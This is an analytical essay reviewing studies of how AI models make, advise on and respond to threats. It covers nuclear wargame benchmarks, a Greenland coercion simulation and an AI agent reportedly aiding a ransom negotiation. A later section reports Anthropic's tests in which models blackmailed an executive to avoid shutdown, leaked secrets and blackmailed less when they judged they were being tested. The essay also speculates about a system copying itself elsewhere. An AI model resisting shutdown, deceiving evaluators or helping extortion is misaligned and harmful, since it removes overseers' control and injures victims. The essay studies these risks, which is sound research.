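Most experiments on how AI models handle threats put them in charge of a country in a simulated crisis. A few other studies look at models that advise people or make threats themselves. Criminals have also begun using AI to help with extortion.

### Models in charge of a country

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran invented countries in wargames. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases these ended in nuclear war. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

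The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Few studies compare models with people, so it is often hard to tell whether a model escalates more than an official would.

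Payne used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total. In each game, two nuclear-armed states fought over territory. Both models chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could do something else. The side that chose the more aggressive option gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

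The models made 285 conditional threats, of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. Payne concludes that threats provoke escalation more often than compliance, but the remaining 73% includes opponents who carried on as before. He also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If that rate was 15%, the threats probably helped, but if it was 40%, they probably made things worse.

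GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often did less than it had threatened. Claude made only 34 and usually carried them out. Their threats worked about equally often, 27% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Claude. Still, the opponents' written reasoning shows that they learned to discount GPT-5.2's warnings. In one game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff because of GPT-5.2's record. GPT-5.2 then ordered a series of nuclear strikes, which a rule simulating accidents turned into an all-out attack.

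Gemini had reasonably inferred p_r, the probability of harm after a refusal, from GPT-5.2's earlier behavior. But the game was about to end with GPT-5.2 behind, so GPT-5.2 no longer had a reason to hold back. A target should therefore be careful about relying on a threatener's past bluffs if the threatener now has less to lose.

The accident rule also shows how a target can misread a threatener's intentions. In 18 of the 21 games, the simulation replaced at least one nuclear-level choice with a more aggressive action. Only the model whose choice was replaced knew that this was an accident. The instructions prompted that model to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did, and the opponents took the accidents for deliberate attacks.

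### Why no model gave in

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model picked any of them in about 650 choices. The most accommodating move any model made was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have taught models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

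The rules probably also discouraged the models from conceding. A game could end in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or a decision on territory when time ran out, but never in a settlement that both sides preferred to fighting. The models were also told that backing down would be disastrous. In one scenario, allies would defect to the rival, and in another, the leaders would be imprisoned or executed. A person playing to win under these rules would have had little reason to concede either.

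Models do give in under other conditions. In the surrogate goal experiments, some older models gave in even to pointless threats until the researchers changed the models' instructions. Payne's result is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do if a limited concession could end a dispute.

The rules also encouraged nuclear escalation, because a threat to destroy the enemy's cities gained much less territory if neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but this figure counts every game where a model chose a limited nuclear strike or any option higher on the list. Two of those higher options are threats, so the figure could include games where neither side used a nuclear weapon.

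Using nuclear weapons rarely made the opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated 18% of the time according to the main text, or 14% (4 of 28 cases) according to an appendix.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, which few reached. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
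| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Games where GPT-5.2 went at least as far as a limited nuclear strike | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost when there was no deadline, but escalated sharply as defeat approached when there was one. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that people rate highly, gave the model a strong preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. Even then, it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, though it reached that level twice because of the accident rule.

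The sample is small, but the change is unlikely to be pure luck. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling in the games with deadlines. But the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would mean the end of the player's government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

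The side making a threat usually sets the deadline, so a government that tests its AI advisor only in unhurried exercises could get quite different advice during an ultimatum. The government should run the same exercise several times with different deadlines to find out before a crisis whether the advice changes.

### What models recommend

Officials are more likely to ask a model for a recommendation than to put it in charge. Jensen and colleagues tested what eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, would recommend in 151 nuclear policy scenarios based on academic research and historical data. Each model answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

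In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state was in a crisis and could avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 22% for GLM, both Chinese models.

These rates are the share of single answers, while Payne's far higher 95% is the share of whole games. His games averaged about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. Some of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from counting answers rather than games, and some probably comes from Payne's rules.

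Models often changed their answer when Jensen and colleagues asked the same question with the options in a different order. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

| Model | Questions where all five answers agreed | Questions that got both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

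An official who asks once won't see this disagreement. Asking several times, in separate conversations, is an easy way to find out how much the advice varies. But consistent advice isn't necessarily good. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. For example, a quarter of the answers for China that Jensen and colleagues examined in detail mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

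Wording had a smaller effect. When the researchers added sentences describing the crisis as a threat to the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the rate of nuclear recommendations rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

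A threatener could word its message to push an AI advisor towards panic or retaliation. As one precaution, a person can restate the demand in neutral language and compare the advisor's responses to the two versions.

Jensen and colleagues have no expert answers to compare with the models' answers. The fixed options also left out much of what a threatened government might do, such as consulting allies, making a conditional offer or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" in a small check, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises. The original options didn't include meeting a demand, so the benchmark doesn't measure how readily a model would advise giving in.

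### A strong ally and a weak one

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated the American attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark, which resembles a threat from a much stronger party more closely than a conflict between two roughly equal superpowers does. Eight AI models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games.

All eight models became more aggressive when the scenario emphasised that the United States might use coercion. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of games, and three of the models accounted for all of these. In the games played in English, reminding the models about international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation almost back to its usual level.

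This fits the idea that pressure from a stronger party can increase resistance. But escalation goes further than refusal, because Denmark can decline to sell Greenland without threatening anyone. The models were also probably trained on a lot of text about the real dispute, in which Denmark rejected the American approaches and spent more on Arctic defence. Their responses may reflect what happened as much as any reasoning about what a weak state should do.

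### Advice to people

The board game Diplomacy has been the main test of whether AI advice helps people negotiate. Seven players make private deals that nobody has to keep, then move their armies at the same time. Feng Gu, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues adapted Cicero, an AI system that plays the game very well, to suggest moves and messages to human players (*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, 2024).

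In a dozen games, the advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them. Having advice available seemed to help even when players didn't follow it, perhaps because it made them consider moves they would have missed. This is encouraging for advisors that point out overlooked options and leave the decision to people.

Gu and colleagues tested whether Cicero's advice improved people's play in Diplomacy. Players can threaten each other in the game, but the experiment did not test whether the advice helped them respond to threats. Cicero was also a stronger player than most of the people the novices were playing against. People facing a superior AI adversary would be in the reverse position, with the more capable side against them.

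*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) tested how far people defer to AI recommendations. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

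The participants in this study were identifying aircraft, a task with a right answer, and nobody was threatening them. An official facing an ultimatum has less to check the advice against and a strong wish to share the blame. Both might make her defer to the advice more than the participants did, although fear could also make her distrust a machine.

Deference makes inconsistent advice more dangerous. Suppose an advisor recommends retaliation in two answers out of five. A minister who asks once and always follows the advice has a 40% chance of retaliating, and whether she does is largely luck. If she asks five times and sees that the answers disagree, she has a reason to recheck the facts before acting.

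Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that people can find nuclear threats more believable when an automated system would carry them out. This supports the earlier argument about automatic devices, though the participants were judging imaginary threats.

### AI in a ransom negotiation

In November 2026, Israeli media reported that Russian hackers had used an AI agent to help extort money from a large Israeli company. Israel National News' *How Russian hackers tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company* describes the negotiation, based on a Channel 12 report and research by the security firm Gambit Security.

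1. The hackers stole about half a million files, including financial reports and bank details, and asked the agent how much the company could pay.
2. The agent estimated $500,000 and helped them write a demand for that amount, in return for not publishing the files.
3. A company representative answered that his manager would never approve a sum like that. He said that experts put the usual cost of such an attack at $60,000 to $80,000, and that he was willing to negotiate.
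4. The hackers gave this reply to the agent, which took it as a sign that the company was open to a deal. It suggested describing the ransom as "insurance" against the damage from publication instead of as a penalty.

The agent first estimated the most the company could afford to pay. A threatener usually has to guess this, and may ask for too little, or for so much that they get nothing. The agent could narrow the guess in minutes by reading the company's accounts. Lawfare reports that FulcrumSec, a group that steals data and demands money not to release it, also uses AI to analyse stolen files and justify the size of its ransoms.

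A company shouldn't pay a ransom just because it can afford to. If publishing the files would cost it $300,000, it should refuse a demand for $500,000. The hackers may misjudge the damage, and the victim can truthfully tell them that it would be smaller than the ransom.

In its reply, the company made the kind of mistake an advisor could catch. Its representative quoted a range of $60,000 to $80,000, suggesting a price the company might accept, before he had learned anything about whether the hackers would keep their word. A safer first reply would have acknowledged the message and asked for a list of the stolen files, without mentioning money.

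An advisor could also have pointed out that "insurance" was the wrong word. An insurer pays for damage that somebody else causes, but these hackers would cause the damage themselves and could still do so after being paid.

One of Gambit's researchers recommends good backups, which let a victim recover locked files without negotiating. But backups do little to stop these hackers from publishing what they stole. Storing a smaller amount of sensitive data, and encrypting it, would have reduced the harm more directly.

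Gambit sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress how new and dangerous they are. It says this is one of the first cases it has found in which AI helped with the negotiation as well as the break-in. The victim is anonymous, and NEWSru.co.il's *Российский хакер поручил ИИ взломать сеть израильской компании и вести торг* (2026) says it is not known whether the company paid. The two outlets differ on whether there was one hacker or a group.

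Gambit's earlier work has some independent support. *Tel Aviv-based firm helps uncover Russian-speaking hackers’ use of SpaceX’s AI tool*, a Reuters story in The Times of Israel, covers a different gang that accidentally left its conversations with an AI coding assistant on an open server. Reuters read part of the logs and identified six victims, but could not establish how much the assistant contributed to the break-ins. The reports on the Israeli company mention no similar outside check.

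Unlike JadePuffer's agent, which lost the key to the files it had encrypted, the agent in the Israeli case advised the hackers on dealing with their victim. People still chose to make the demand and decided whether to follow the agent's suggestions. Nobody can say how much the hackers gained from using the agent without knowing how the negotiation ended and what they would have demanded on their own.

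### Models that blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would make threats on their own initiative. Researchers gave 16 models from Anthropic and other companies access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down at five that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

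| Model | Share of runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes excerpts in which Anthropic interprets the models' behavior as the result of deliberate strategic reasoning, not a mistake. Some models also leaked company secrets in other scenarios. Anthropic added that it knew of no case of a model behaving this way in real use.

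Critics object that the scenario was contrived. The emails gave the model a motive, a secret and a deadline, and left it few other ways to avoid being shut down. A model trained on fiction might recognise the start of a blackmail story and continue it. Anthropic accepted that its scenarios were artificial and that putting so much relevant information together may have made blackmail an unusually obvious option.

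In a version of the experiment where Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as play-acting. It also suggests that tests could understate how often a model would make threats in real use, at least if the model can tell that it is being tested. However, the result is only a correlation, and what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

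The rates describe models from 2025, since replaced by newer ones. They also can't be compared directly with results for newer models, because the scenario is now famous. A model that never blackmails the executive may have learned to behave better in general, or may only have learned to recognise this story. To find out which, testers would need scenarios with different secrets and different ways for the model to protect itself.

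The executive himself has good reasons to refuse. If he keeps the system running, it will still have his secret and could use it again whenever anyone proposes a replacement, so F, the harm from later demands, is very high. He may also be able to block the threat. If a colleague has a 90% chance of cutting off the system's email before it can send anything, p_r is at most 10%.

He can do this because the system depends on computers that people control, and because it revealed its intentions while they still had that control. Anthropic's tests measured whether models would make a threat, not how real people would answer one. A much more capable system might see that this threat was weak and wait, or quietly copy itself elsewhere before making it.

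### Testing against a stronger adversary

No published test has set people and their AI advisors against an adversary far more capable than both. Payne's models were fairly evenly matched, Cicero was on the side of the people it advised, and the hackers' agent gave suggestions to other humans. Such a test is hard to run because anyone who had such an adversary could probably use it as an advisor too.

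Researchers could still study smaller gaps in capability. They could give volunteers $100 each and let a recent model threaten to destroy the money unless they handed some of it over. Some volunteers would have no advisor, some an older and weaker model, and some a model as capable as the one making the threat. They could then repeat the experiment with weaker and weaker advisors to see how quickly the benefit of advice disappears.

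The most useful measure would be how much money people had left after several rounds, since paying at once may look sensible until the next demand arrives. The threatener would also need reasons both to keep its promises and to break them. Otherwise the experiment would test whether people believe threats but not whether they can judge assurances.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Payne's. If advice reduced the share of people who give in from 50% to 40%, researchers would need about 390 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is affordable with $100 at stake, but people may behave differently when the threat is to their families or their country.

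The results would also be hard to extend to a superintelligence. If advice from a model slightly weaker than the adversary kept most of its value, that would be a reason to give governments good advisors now. But the same might not hold against a far more capable adversary, which could win in a way that didn't come up in the experiment, such as persuading the advisor to change sides.
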